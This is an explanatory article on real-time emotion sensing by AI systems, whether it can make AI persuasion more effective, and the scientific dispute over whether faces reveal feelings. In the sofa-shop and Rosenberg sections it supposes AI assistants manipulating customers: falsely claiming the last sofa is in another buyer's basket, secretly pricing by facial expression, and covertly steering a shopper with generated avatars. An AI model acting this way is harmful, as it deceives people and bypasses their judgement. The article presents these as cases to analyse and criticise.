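# Real-time emotion sensing and AI persuasion

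## How an AI system can use a person's emotional signals to persuade

Emotion recognition technology is software that estimates how a person feels from signals such as facial movements, tone of voice, heartbeat or eye movements. It belongs to affective computing, a field covering machines that recognise, interpret or simulate human feelings. Rosalind Picard named the field in 1997. Much of this software gives its estimates to another person. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the technology, lists systems that help teachers judge whether a class is paying attention, help doctors diagnose depression and keep drowsy people from driving.

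A conversational AI system can also use the estimate to choose what to say next. An assistant might apologise when it detects irritation in a customer's voice, or mention the guarantee when it detects doubt. Companies already sell the parts for such systems. Even if the estimates are reliable, acting on them may not make an AI system any better at changing people's minds.

### The sensing loop

The system repeats four steps for as long as the conversation lasts:

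1. A camera, microphone or wearable sensor measures the person's face, voice or pulse.
2. Software infers a state from the measurement. The result may be a label such as "angry" or a score on a scale.
3. The system chooses its next message in the light of that result. It can change the words, the tone of voice, the pace or the subject.
4. The sensors measure the reaction to the new message, and the cycle starts again.

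This cycle is the sensing loop. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the steps fit together in practice. It describes a research voice assistant from Columbia University that accepts readings from a webcam, a heart monitor, skin sensors or an electrode headset. The system represents a feeling with two numbers, each between −1 and 1. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Anger, for example, has negative valence and high arousal, while contentment has positive valence and low arousal.

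A classifier examines the webcam image and assigns a probability $p_k$ to each emotion $k$ on its list. Every emotion has a fixed position $\mu_k$ on the plane that valence and arousal form, and the software takes the weighted average:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k$$

A face that the classifier rates as 70% frustrated and 30% neutral therefore lands seven tenths of the way from neutral to frustrated. The software writes the two numbers into the language model's instructions. The model receives these along with the user's speech and produces a spoken reply that fits both.

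To train the model to use the numbers, Dindar and colleagues generated 500 emotionally flat questions and paired each with twelve different answers, one per emotion. Each question stays the same across the twelve emotions, so only the numbers indicate which answer fits. Human raters later scored the emotional fit of the assistant's replies at 3.86, compared with 2.23 for the model it was built on. These scores measure tact, and the researchers aimed to comfort and reassure people, not persuade them. The ten people in their webcam trial were also acting out emotions on request.

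### Words for what the software detects

Affect is the broad term for feeling, including moods. One way to describe it is by valence and arousal. A more familiar way is to sort it into a small set of basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness. According to a theory developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman, each basic emotion has its own facial expression that people everywhere share, though other psychologists dispute this. Prégent recounts that engineers worried that people could hide their true feelings, and favoured Ekman's theory because it seemed to offer a way around the problem. In 2016, Amazon and Microsoft both launched services that sorted faces into a handful of such emotion categories.

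Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed of speech, as distinct from its words. In *The Science of What a Voice Reveals*, Hume AI, a company that sells voice and emotion software, gives the example of a long pause before "yes". The pause changes what the yes means, but a written transcript leaves it out.

A salesperson would want to notice hesitation, but it is not one of Ekman's basic emotions. Valence and arousal also capture it poorly, because a slightly unpleasant, low-energy reading could equally indicate boredom. Newer commercial systems have many more labels for emotional states.

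### Products on sale

Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* describes a service that lets developers stream live audio or camera frames and receive scores during the conversation. The service scores each stretch of speech using a list of 413 expressions, such as amusement, and 190 vocal qualities, such as monotone. It scores faces using 48 expressions and 27 descriptions of what is visible, such as a smile. Hume AI suggests using the live scores to route or monitor a call, and proposes on its sales page that they guide a voice agent's "next response, tone, or pace". The sample readout on that page shows scores of 0.35 for interest and 0.28 for hesitation.

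Such a score describes how a person comes across. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an earlier version of the service that closed in June 2026, explained that a score reflects how likely an average observer would be to use that word for the expression. It warned that the scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". It also advised developers to turn the scores into a sentence, such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated", and feed that to an ordinary language model. This takes very little engineering, so almost any chatbot can become part of a sensing loop.

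Other systems can respond to emotion without labeling it. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio, so a speaker's tone can change the answer without the software recording a label such as "frustrated". Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called "affective dialog" that lets the Gemini model adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. The guide mentions no emotion score that developers can read. The same interface accepts at most one camera image per second, so it can miss a brief expression. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, affective dialog is a feature of an older Gemini 2.5 model and does not apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live.

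Hume AI's voice agent, EVI, combines the two designs. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* describes a model that measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech and answers frustration in an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. The developer also receives the expression scores, attached to the transcript. eWEEK's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with Hume AI in January 2026 and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several engineers.

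A system is easier to audit if it labels emotions. An auditor can compare a log of emotion scores with the assistant's replies and see what it did each time the score for hesitation rose. If the model responds to tone directly, there is no such log, so the auditor would have to speak the same words in different tones many times and compare the answers.

### A sales assistant with a webcam

Suppose a furniture shop runs a video assistant on its website, and a customer has agreed to switch on the webcam. The assistant states the price of a sofa. The customer looks away and takes three seconds to answer, and the software returns a high score for hesitation. The assistant can now offer a discount, press harder for the sale or change the subject.

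Which of these will work depends on why the customer is hesitating. A discount helps if the customer is worried about the price. If the customer is wondering whether the sofa will fit through the front door, a discount costs the shop money without resolving the worry. The system can tell from the score that the customer is hesitating, but not why.

Persuasion means changing a person's belief, attitude or choice through communication, and includes much honest selling. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons the person can assess. Researchers emphasise different features of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as influencing someone without their "full awareness or understanding". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which deliberately subverts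 honesty, transparency and autonomy, with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly and plays on emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

The sofa assistant could do either with the same camera and the same score. It could ask what is holding the customer back and answer truthfully, with the measurements and the returns policy. It could also falsely claim that another buyer has the last sofa in their basket, because hesitant customers tend to give in when told this.

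A genuine discount is harder to classify as manipulation or fair persuasion if the shop offers it only to customers whose faces show doubt, without telling them why. The lower price is a real reason to buy, and the customer can weigh it. But the customer does not know that the shop based the price on their facial expression, or that they would have been charged more if they had looked keener. The shop's conduct is easier to call manipulation if the definition depends on what the customer is aware of than if it depends on whether the customer received reasons they could assess.

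The feedback loop does not itself favour honest messages. If the shop's software counts only sales as success, it will repeat whichever message tends to precede a purchase, whether that is the truth about the returns policy or the lie about the last sofa.

### The feedback-control argument

Louis Rosenberg, an augmented reality researcher at the company Unanimous AI, makes the best-developed case for worrying about this in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026). Augmented reality blends computer-generated objects into a person's view of the real world. Rosenberg borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system on target, and starts with the example of a thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the controller turns the heater on or off whenever the reading strays from the target.

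Rosenberg then replaces the house with a person. Cameras, microphones and perhaps a heart-rate monitor replace the thermometer, and a generative AI system replaces the thermostat. The target temperature becomes an "influence objective" from a paying sponsor, such as getting this person to buy a particular car. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg calls this danger the AI Manipulation Problem.

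His main example takes place in a coffeehouse. A man shopping for a new car wears augmented-reality glasses, and while he glances away, the system adds a lifelike couple to the next table. They chat about a car they have just bought. His focus sharpens when they mention the engine, so they move on to performance. When his focus fades as they discuss the sound system, they drop the subject. He never speaks to them and has no idea that the system is adjusting their conversation in response to his face and breathing.

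Rosenberg also points out that the system can read the person's emotions, but the person learns nothing from the avatar's face because the software generates its expression. The platform can record which tactics worked and use them next time through a different character. He thinks the result could be "the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed", and wants regulators to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact.

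A thermostat can keep a room warm without any information about the insulation or an open window, because it corrects its errors. By the same reasoning, an AI system might be able to persuade a customer without understanding them, by trying different things and watching what happens.

The thermostat comparison also overstates how well the system can persuade. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but the sofa assistant's webcam records a customer's face rather than the purchase the shop wants. Turning up a heater always warms the room, whereas pressing harder makes some customers buy and others leave. The assistant also has perhaps a dozen exchanges in which to correct itself, while a thermostat has all winter. Even without sensors, a chatbot gets feedback when customers say things like "that's more than I wanted to spend", so a camera is useful only if it adds information that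 their words don't.

Rosenberg offers reasoning and scenarios, not an experiment. Popular versions of the argument rely on a different kind of evidence. In spring 2024, just after Hume AI launched EVI, New Atlas published *GPT-4 is 82% more persuasive than humans*. It described a study in which a chatbot argued better when it knew its opponent's age, education and politics, and invited readers to imagine the effect of adding live emotional data. But the study tested personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about the recipient that are usually known before the conversation starts, so it does not show that live emotional data would add to the effect.

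### What has to hold

Emotion sensing makes a persuader stronger only if the signal carries information relevant to the person's choice. Prégent calls the difficulty indeterminacy, because a smile or a frown can have many causes. The sofa customer who appears to be frowning may be squinting at the small print. Engineers like pulse and sweat because they are harder to fake, but a racing heart can accompany delight as well as alarm. Engineers also can't check the software's answer against the feeling itself. They score it against ground truth, the answers they treat as correct, which for emotions are usually an observer's labels or the person's own reports.

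The system also has to extract useful information from the signal, and access to the audio doesn't guarantee that it will. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), which Hume AI published on Hugging Face, describes a benchmark on which the company evaluated more than 40 voice models. Some speech-to-speech models with full access to the audio still relied mainly on the words and overlooked tone, pacing and hesitation. When a bank's voice agent asks whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment, a firm "yes" and a faltering one can mean very different things, and many models miss the difference. Hume AI sells evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in finding the gap, though the result is also evidence against assuming that any AI system with a microphone can read its user's emotions.

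The usefulness of an emotion label depends on more than its accuracy. Software that mistakes concentration for doubt could still help the shop if the customers it flags happen to be the ones who respond to a discount. Even a perfectly accurate label could be useless if the assistant has no better pitch for doubtful customers than the one it gives confident ones.

Last, the changed message has to work better than the one the system would have sent anyway. Comparing a sensing assistant with a rigid script cannot show this, because the sensing assistant may do well simply by varying its approach. A sham-signal control is a better test. The shop runs two identical assistants, both told to adapt to the customer's face, but gives one of them scores recorded from somebody else. If both sell the same number of sofas, the real signals did not improve sales.

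## Do faces show what people feel? The 2019 review and the dispute that followed

The sofa shop's webcam is useful only if a customer's face shows something about what the customer feels. Psychologists have argued over this for more than fifty years. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, five researchers from different theoretical camps reviewed the evidence together (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). They concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown. They added that technology companies were trying to do this because the companies had misunderstood the science.

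The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides run three claims together:

- Universality: people everywhere express anger, fear and a few other emotions with the same facial movements.
- Statistical information: some facial movements are more common during one emotion than during others, so seeing the movement shifts the odds.
- Individual reading: an observer or a computer can tell what one person feels from one face.

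Any of these can be true even if the next is not. For example, people all over the world might smile slightly more often when they are happy, but a single smile would still reveal little about how that person feels. The sofa shop doesn't need expressions to be universal, since it could train its software on local customers, but it does need information about the particular customer on the screen.

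### Basic emotion theory and its rivals

Charles Darwin argued in 1872 that humans share at least some facial expressions. In the 1960s Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested the idea on people who had seen little of Western culture, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea. In their best-known experiment, published in 1971, they told 189 adults and 130 children short stories about emotional events and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. The Fore mostly picked the faces the researchers expected.

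Basic emotion theory grew out of this work. It holds that evolution gave each of certain emotions a typical facial expression. For anger, this is a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tight lips. The theory allows for variation, which its supporters attribute to causes outside the emotion itself, such as a social norm (a "display rule") against showing anger to the boss. But the typical expression should still be common and distinctive enough for others to recognise the emotion from it.

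In rival theories, the variation is normal. Constructionists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, hold that "anger" is a name for a varied group of episodes, and that people move their faces in whatever way suits the situation. Behavioural ecologists see facial movements as signals of what a person intends to do, so a scowl can be a warning whether or not the person feels angry.

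The two camps are closer than their public arguments suggest. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist and a leading defender of Ekman's approach, co-wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. In a reply to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, posted on Ekman's website, Ekman and Keltner objected that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. The two camps still disagree about how much expressions vary and whether the supposedly typical ones are in fact typical.

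Barrett and colleagues describe an "emerging consensus" that expressions depend heavily on context. They also cite a survey by Ekman in which 119 of 149 emotion researchers said there was compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. The survey had no question about variability, so a researcher could consistently hold both views.

### The review's four tests

When people see a smile and conclude that someone is happy, they reason backwards from an effect to its cause. Most experiments run in the other direction: researchers provoke an emotion and watch the face. These give two different probabilities,

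$$P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{anger}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{anger}\mid\text{scowl}),$$

and software that reads emotions needs the one on the right. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial movement has to meet before anyone can treat it as the expression of an emotion.

Reliability means people usually make a particular facial movement when they feel the emotion. If angry people seldom scowl, an observer who waits for a scowl will miss most anger. Specificity means people rarely make the movement without feeling that emotion. If people also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or hungry, an observer can't infer anger from a scowl alone. Generalisability means the pattern holds outside the laboratory and in other cultures. Validity means the person really is in that emotional state, and not just in a situation the researcher expected to be upsetting.

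The reviewers rated reliability as weak at 20–39%, moderate at 40–69% and strong at 70% or more. They adapted these bands from a 1999 paper that Keltner, one of the defenders, wrote with Jonathan Haidt. Haidt and Keltner had designed them for studies in which people name the emotion in a photograph, but the reviewers also applied them to what faces do during an emotion.

### How often feelings produce the expected face

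In a typical experiment, participants watch a film clip or experience some other emotional event and report how they feel. Trained coders then review video of each face using the Facial Action Coding System, which catalogues visible movements, such as a lowered brow or raised cheeks, without assigning emotions to them.

The main figures in the review came from Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who had pooled 47 such studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. In studies that measured intensity, the average correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was .32. Most of the studies did not report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion, so the reviewers could not estimate specificity.

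Field studies gave similar results. After winning a judo match, which ought to make people happy, 8 of 55 fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in another gave the eye-crinkling smile that is supposed to mark real happiness. As a behavioural ecologist would expect, whether the fighters were interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they said they were.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) published an updated analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the rate to 23%. The correlation between the intensity of feeling and expression was .30. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The 2019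 review had drawn on an earlier version of their work, so the two publications don't independently confirm each other.

Defenders of basic emotion theory see the same numbers as support for it. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) pointed out that the association is strong by the standards of social psychology, up to one and a half times as large as the field's typical effect. It also exceeds about three quarters of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in social and personality research. They thought Durán and Fernández-Dols had underestimated the association, for example by leaving studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness.

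A correlation of .30 partly supports both sides. It is respectable for a psychological theory and strong evidence that expressions carry statistical information about feelings. But differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the variation in expression (.30 squared). The average effect in social psychology is a poor benchmark for a product that has to judge individual customers correctly.

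The link between feelings and expressions may look weak partly because of measurement error. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that identifies an emotion independently. In anger, for instance, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely mostly on what participants report, and people may misjudge their feelings or struggle to put them into words. Such errors lower the observed correlation. If the measures of feeling and of expression each had a reliability of .7, an observed correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .43. This helps basic emotion theory more than it helps the sofa shop, because measuring feelings more accurately would not change how often customers smile when they are pleased.

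Display rules could also explain missing expressions, as participants may have been hiding their feelings. Infants can't deliberately mask theirs, so studying them is a way to check this explanation. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie and then took it away, and the babies scowled. The scowls looked like anger, but members of the same team later concluded that these movements go with distress in general. So even without masking, the babies' faces seem to have shown that they were unhappy, but not which negative emotion they felt.

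### What a scowl means

Actors have the opposite incentive to people who mask their feelings, since their job is to make emotion visible. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used 604 photographs from two books in which professionals acted out detailed scenes. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people rate the scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the faces, and three experts coded the facial movements. They then scored how closely each face matched the predicted expression for its scene:

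$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{number of movements the two expressions share}}{\text{total number of movements in both expressions}}$$

A score of 1 means the two expressions contain the same movements, and 0 means they have none in common. The median score was below .4 for most emotions, but it was .50 for happiness and .44 for both fear and surprise. The median for awe was .63, but only two scenes called for awe.

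The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and half of all their scowls came in scenes about some other emotion. Anger still had the most distinctive expression of the nine emotions that Le Mau and colleagues could compare. When they kept only the most intense scenes, the predicted expressions became less distinctive, possibly because intense scenes evoked several emotions at once.

How often a scowl means anger also depends on how common anger is. It was very common in the photographs, where 128 of the 604 scenes were about anger. Actors scowled in 30% of those, or about 38 scenes. They scowled in the same number of the other 476 scenes, or about 8% of them.

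Suppose customers in the sofa shop scowl at these rates, and 20 out of every 1,000 are angry at a given moment. Six of the 20 angry customers scowl, and so do about 78 of the 980 who aren't angry. If the software reports anger whenever it detects a scowl, it will be right 6 times in 84, or 7% of the time. A scowl carries information, since it more than triples the probability that a customer is angry, from 2% to 7%, but it is still a bad basis for apologising to a customer.

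Le Mau and colleagues also tested how much observers get from the face itself. One group rated the emotion in a photograph of a face, another rated a description of the scene, and a third rated the two together. The scene ratings predicted the combined ratings better than the face ratings did, with average correlations of .74 for the scene and .56 for the face. The face still contributed, and in judgements of anger it contributed more than the scene.

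In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of a woman's face that viewers tend to misread. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating her victory over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. One photograph isn't enough to establish how often such mistakes happen, so ratings of hundreds of photographs are more useful.

An AI sales assistant also has some context, including the price it has just quoted and the customer's reply. A frown at that moment is probably about the price, but the software might have inferred the customer's concern without a camera.

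The actors' photographs are limited evidence. The actors may not have felt the emotions they were performing, so the study concerns how people portray emotions. Still pictures also leave out facial movement, which affects how people interpret a face. Some of the characters may have been trying to hide their anger, and a good actor would then hide it too. Barrett was also the senior author of this study, so it does not come from a neutral party.

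### How a list of words raises agreement

Much of the evidence for universality comes from experiments that do not measure felt emotion. Researchers show people a posed face and ask which emotion it expresses, usually with a list of words to choose from. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time. Barrett and colleagues also discuss a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 similar experiments, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Participants recognised the expected emotions far more often than chance, especially in faces from their own culture. All but four experiments used a fixed set of answers, and all but four used posed faces.

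A short list can raise agreement, for example when it leaves out the word a participant would have chosen. A participant may think a scowling man is puzzled. If the list offers only happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, "anger" is the closest word, and the researchers record a correct answer. In a 1996 experiment, James Carroll and James Russell gave participants stories that fitted other states, and the participants described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled" and gasping faces as "pained".

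The list can also make the task easier than it looks. If happiness is the only pleasant word listed, participants can match it to a smile just by noticing that the person looks pleased. They may also learn the expected pairings during the experiment. Barrett and colleagues report that the method produces agreement even for invented emotions with made-up expressions.

Agreement drops when people have to supply their own words. In a 2018 study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, speakers of several languages labelled photographs this way. For the faces closest to the classic expressions, they described a smile with a word for happiness 49% of the time, a scowl with a word for anger 40% of the time and a wrinkled nose with a word for disgust 25% of the time. All three figures are well above what random guessing among all possible words would produce, but far below 85%.

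Ekman objected to free labelling, arguing that facial expressions did not evolve to represent particular words, that translators may find no exact equivalent for an emotion word, and that researchers have no agreed way of deciding which answers count as synonyms. If one person writes "grieving" and another "blue", the result depends on whether the researcher counts both as sadness. Barrett and colleagues reply that the mismatch between faces and words and the problem of translation affect tests with a list of words just as much, and that researchers can use standard databases to group synonyms.

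Both methods measure agreement among observers. Even if every observer called a scowl angry, they could all be wrong about the person scowling. Software can have the same problem, because it may be predicting the word an observer would choose, as Hume AI explained about its own scores.

### Differences between cultures

When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had measured how people in remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotions. The closest they found was an experiment in which Ekman asked Fore participants to show how their faces would look in various stories. American students watched videos of nine of the participants and picked the intended emotion from six options. They were right 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but their rates for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were no better than guessing.

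More recent studies have found larger differences in how people interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, could match a story to the expected face when one option looked pleasant and the other unpleasant, but they had much more trouble choosing between two unpleasant faces. Of 27 Hadza who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably chose the gasping face for a story about fear. When they supplied their own words, the Hadza called scowls angry 65% of the time, but they also often called frowns, wrinkled noses and gasps angry.

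Some participants in these societies didn't name a feeling and described the gasping face as "looking". Richard Sorenson, an anthropologist who worked on the early Fore studies, said the researchers asked people who gave answers like this for an emotion word instead. That would have hidden a cultural difference, because some communities consider other people's minds unknowable and read a face as a clue to what someone will do next.

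The largest study on the other side, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), covers everyday life in places with internet access. The researchers applied machine learning to six million public videos from 144 countries. Cowen and Prasad (2021) describe the method in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*. One neural network learned from human raters to recognise facial expressions such as amusement, awe and triumph. Another identified the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, and compared the patterns between regions.

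All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held across the world. Awe was associated with fireworks, amusement with practical jokes and triumph with sport. On average, 70% of the pattern in one region was shared with the others, and neighbouring regions were more alike than distant ones. For the first three million videos, the network that identified contexts processed the images, so faces might have influenced its results. For the other three million, the researchers used a network that processed only titles and descriptions, and the finding still held.

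In an article by Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley, Keltner said that the findings support Darwin's theory that facial expression of emotion is universal. They do support a version of universality that links expressions to situations, but no one asked the people in the videos how they felt. Someone at a fireworks display may look awestruck while worrying about the drive home. According to Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture*, the raters were English speakers in India who chose from set labels. A network trained on their judgements can show that the face these raters call "awe" appears at fireworks displays in Brazil, but it can't show that Brazilians would call it awe.

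The 70% measures how similar the patterns are from region to region, however weak the individual associations may be. It is not an accuracy rate, though people sometimes mistake it for one. If smiles were only slightly more common at weddings than elsewhere, and this were true in every region, that part of the pattern would be perfectly preserved, but a smile would still be a poor way to tell whether someone was at a wedding.

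Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined cultural differences in perception more directly in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from 4,659 photographs and rate them in their own languages for 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network distinguished 28 dimensions of meaning in the imitated faces. This suggests that six basic emotions are too few to describe what people see in a face, and Keltner's and Barrett's camps agree on this. But participants were again judging photographs, and their judgements don't establish what the people pictured felt.

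### One face and many faces

In another study from the same camp, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues did ask people what they felt. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of participants, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos, which ranged from births and funerals to practical jokes. They then used descriptions of the facial expressions, some by human raters and some by a neural network, to predict what viewers had reported feeling about each video.

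With a single recording per video, their predictions correlated with the average viewer's feelings at .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. They estimated that averaging the expressions of many viewers would raise these correlations to .70 and .80. Averaging many faces therefore turned a modestly informative signal of feelings into a very informative one.

Averaging helps because people react so differently. One American viewer's face captured only 14.5% of the useful variation in the average expression, and one Japanese viewer's face captured 3.1%. If a single face captures a share $s$, then the average of $N$ faces captures

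$$\frac{Ns}{1 - s + Ns}$$

which for 20 faces comes to 77% in the United States and 39% in Japan. Individual quirks cancel out as more faces come in, and what viewers have in common remains.

This difference matters commercially. A furniture company could film a few hundred volunteers watching two versions of an advertisement and get a decent idea of which one people enjoy more. But the sensing loop on its website reads one customer at a time, so it can't average across people.

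The study's conditions also made faces more likely to reveal feelings. Some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told later ones to react "in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings". Shoppers get no such instruction. However, the researchers compared each person's face with the feelings of other viewers. A face may well track its owner's feelings better than a stranger's, so .26 is not an upper limit on how well faces can indicate a person's own feelings.

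The Japanese recordings suggest that one model won't work equally well everywhere. A model trained in one country did worse in the other, largely because Japanese participants moved their faces less for many emotions, including joy and disgust. Adjusting for the usual intensity of expression in each country removed most of the gap. An assistant tuned on American faces could therefore mistake a delighted customer in Osaka for an indifferent one. However, only 61 people took part in the Japanese survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

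In this study, Japanese and English-speaking viewers agreed more on which emotions the videos evoked than on valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation), although those two ratings may seem more culturally neutral than a list of emotion words. Correlations between the two groups were above .9 for fear, sadness and amusement, .74 for valence, and about zero for arousal.

These findings deserve extra weight where they go against the researchers' interests. Alan Cowen led the study while running Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expressions, yet the study found that a single recording is a weak guide to what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion while holding the opposite theoretical view.

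Neither group has settled how much a system could learn by watching the same person for longer. The sofa assistant sees its customer for several minutes, so it could detect that this man always squints and respond only when his expression changes. Witkower and colleagues complained that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies that track changes within a person out of their main analyses, and expected the association to be stronger with those studies included. Barrett and colleagues also want researchers to follow individuals through many situations, recording voice, posture and surroundings along with the face. A sales chat gives the assistant little time to learn a customer's habits, especially if it sees him in only one situation.

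## How accurately software reads faces and voices

Developers train and test most emotion classifiers to name the emotion an observer would see in a face or hear in a voice, which is easier than identifying what the person feels. On posed facial expressions, the best programs do this about as well as people. Scores are lower for spontaneous expressions and natural speech, and they can fall to almost nothing when researchers compare the output with what people say they felt.

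### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

Face-reading software usually works in three steps, according to *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020). It finds the face in the video, tracks landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and turns their arrangement into a label such as "surprise". Developers train the software for the last step on faces that people have already labelled, adjusting its settings whenever its answer differs from the label. They keep other faces aside for testing.

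A speech classifier learns the same way, from recordings. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the emotion-labelling task in a competition at Interspeech, a speech research conference. The system combines 14 neural networks, most of which process both the sound of a clip and a transcript of the words. If two annotators called a clip happy and one called it neutral, the researchers trained the networks to reproduce that split, not just the majority's answer. When they removed this step from four of the networks, scores fell by an average of 8%.

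The answers used to score emotion-reading software can come from several sources. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* lists databases whose creators asked observers to pick a word, had experts agree on a label, coded muscle movements or asked people about their own feelings. Prégent contrasts emotion-reading software with a dog detector, which developers can check against photographs that they know contain dogs. A score of 90% against observers' labels means only that the software usually agrees with the observers.

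Observers also disagree. The Interspeech competition used podcast clips, and *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators reached no consensus on 15,932 of the training clips, about 19%. The organisers left such clips out of the test set, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). The competition therefore measured performance only on speech whose emotion listeners could agree on, but a sales assistant has to respond to ambiguous speech too.

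Accuracy, the share of answers that match the label, can mislead when one emotion is common. Researchers often report macro-F1 as well. For each emotion they calculate

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and then average the results, so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. For anger, precision is the share of the software's "anger" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of angry faces that it finds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an extreme example. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 35% but a macro-F1 of only 12%, because it tended to answer "neutral" whenever a picture was blurry.

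### Posed and spontaneous faces

Face-reading software has been much less accurate on subtle or lifelike expressions than its near-perfect early results suggested. Dupré and colleagues describe tests in which a program called Facet identified 97% of posed expressions in standard photographs, but only 63% in videos of people imitating real-life expressions. An earlier version of the program recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions and 21% of subtle ones. Human observers' accuracy fell much less, from 88% to 79%.

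Dupré and colleagues compared eight commercial products, including Facet and Microsoft's service, on 937 short videos. In about half of them, 78 people posed the six basic emotions. The other half showed students reacting to film and television scenes. Fourteen volunteers labelled the same videos and were right 72% of the time, while the products ranged from 48% to 62%. The two best products came close to the volunteers on posed faces, but most products did worse on spontaneous ones.

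The spontaneous half of the test also has weaknesses. The people who assembled the videos labelled them by their own judgement, and nobody had validated the labels. Of the 470 videos, 196 showed happiness, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 42% of the time. With only 3 videos showing anger, the test provides almost no evidence of how well any product detects an angry customer.

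Photographs from the web are not necessarily spontaneous either. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) looked for posed images in such collections. It counted a smile as posed if the mouth moved but the cheeks did not rise, and it also checked for recognisable actors and the plain backgrounds typical of stock photographs. It found no consistent method for expressions other than smiles. Even the smile rule is doubtful, since most of the winning judo fighters in the field studies did not give the eye-crinkling smile.

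Newer specialised software can read spontaneous facial expressions very accurately in a laboratory. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.68% accuracy on recordings of 41 people who showed natural reactions, including nervousness and pain, and 86.12% in a test across different datasets. But this system works on moving 3D images of the face, while a customer's webcam supplies 2D video, often in poor light.

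### Multimodal models and faces

A shop can now send a webcam image to a general-purpose multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask what emotion the face shows, so it no longer needs a specialised classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 such models on 11,072 photographs from four standard datasets, giving each model the list of possible answers. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.55%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

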